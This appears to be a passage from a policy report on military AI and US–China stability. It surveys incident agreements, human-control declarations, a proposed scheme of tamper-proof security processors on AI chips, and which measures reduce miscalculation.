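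A state might also use deception. In 1999 Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks for NATO aircraft to bomb, and such decoys could also mislead a recognition program. Jensen and colleagues describe social media accounts, probably linked to the Chinese Communist Party, that used a commercial wargame to show Chinese ships supporting attacks in the Red Sea.

Very accurate surveillance is also dangerous because a government that believes its rival can find all its mobile missiles and submarines may fear losing them and want to strike first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI alone is unlikely to make it possible to find and destroy all of these weapons. Mobile launchers move between the sighting and the strike, and tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors and much better batteries.

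### An agreement on incidents

Most of the proposed agreements are *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines, notifications and rules of behaviour, that reduce the chance of an unintended war without limiting weapons. New treaties look unlikely because nothing has replaced New START, and the five-yearly conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement in 2026.

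CNAS proposed an agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The 1972 agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships, set up signals and provided for regular meetings. The CNAS version would add notice of deployments in disputed areas and possibly a hotline. The proposal's main advantage is that a rival can watch how a drone behaves without reading its code. For example, both sides could promise that their drones would fire only if fired upon, though a drone could still break that rule if its software falsely detected a missile.

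Navies also break rules that hinder them. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow the old law on capturing merchant ships, and the law collapsed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces continued.

The proposal has support from American analysts, and a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, cited the 1972 agreement when he called for confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020. Horowitz still described it only as a possibility in spring 2026. The nearest official step came that September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents involving "Super Intelligence," the administration's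 term for all AI. These would not change the balance of AI power, and they come with no means of verification or enforcement, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

A channel could still be valuable in a crisis. That month, American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

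### Declarations about responsible use and human control

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch it off. Sixty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not binding and does not require governments to publish test results, so rivals learn what a government has promised but not how good its weapons are.

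In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS argues that a government loses little if its rival cheats on such a statement, because most governments would sign only if they already intended to keep people in control. Some might refuse to sign because they fear losing their leaders in a first strike and want a system that would retaliate automatically. Giving up such a system could make them more anxious to fire early. The Biden-Xi statement also does not cover AI that warns of an attack or advises the people who decide. Perry World House notes that governments have found it easy to disavow letting algorithms launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to avoiding it.

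Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). "Involved" could mean very little, since the Minab strike would have met the standard if a person approved it, as Petraeus believes.

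### Hardware that could verify claims

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose enclosing each advanced AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor. The processor could certify what the chip had done, or block uses its owner had agreed to avoid. A government might then prove how it had used a data centre without letting foreign inspectors read its code. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock unless their results matched.

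The rest of the scheme is demanding. An international body would have to approve the design, watch the factories and keep track of the chips. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample. If they examined one device in every thousand, their chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised devices would be

1 − 0.999^*n*.

That is 63% for a batch of 1,000 but only 1% for ten. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

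ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, but the scheme is still a proposal. The scheme focuses on the most powerful chips, so it would reveal more about the training of large models than about the cheap computers that steer drones. A certified test score would help a rival only if the test resembled battle.

### Which proposals address misjudged strength

| Measure | What a rival would learn | Position in late 2026 | What it mainly addresses |
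|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | How machines behave near other forces | Proposed by analysts | Accidents |
| US–China incident channel | What the other side says happened | Announced in September | Accidents |
| Political Declaration | What governments promise about testing and training | Sixty countries, without China or Russia | Accidents and, indirectly, overconfidence |
| Human control of nuclear launch | That a person is supposed to decide | Stated by both presidents in 2024; no treaty | Accidents |
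| Security processors on AI chips | How a data centre used its chips | Research proposal | Part of a rival's strength |

The agreements that have made the most progress concern accidents, probably because both governments benefit when each can quickly tell the other that it did not mean to fire. Information about strength is harder to share, because a government that reveals a weakness may have to accept worse terms in a settlement. A channel for reporting accidents can correct one kind of miscalculation, a wrong belief about what the other side is doing. It does not correct another kind, in which a government rejects a settlement because it overrates its own drones.

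Common testing standards might reduce overconfidence without revealing much about either side's systems. If both sides used a published standard, each would know how lenient the other's tests were, and could judge how far to trust the other's confidence without seeing its code or scores. Honest tests would also show each government where its own software fails. But CNAS points out that better testing would help a rival build better weapons.
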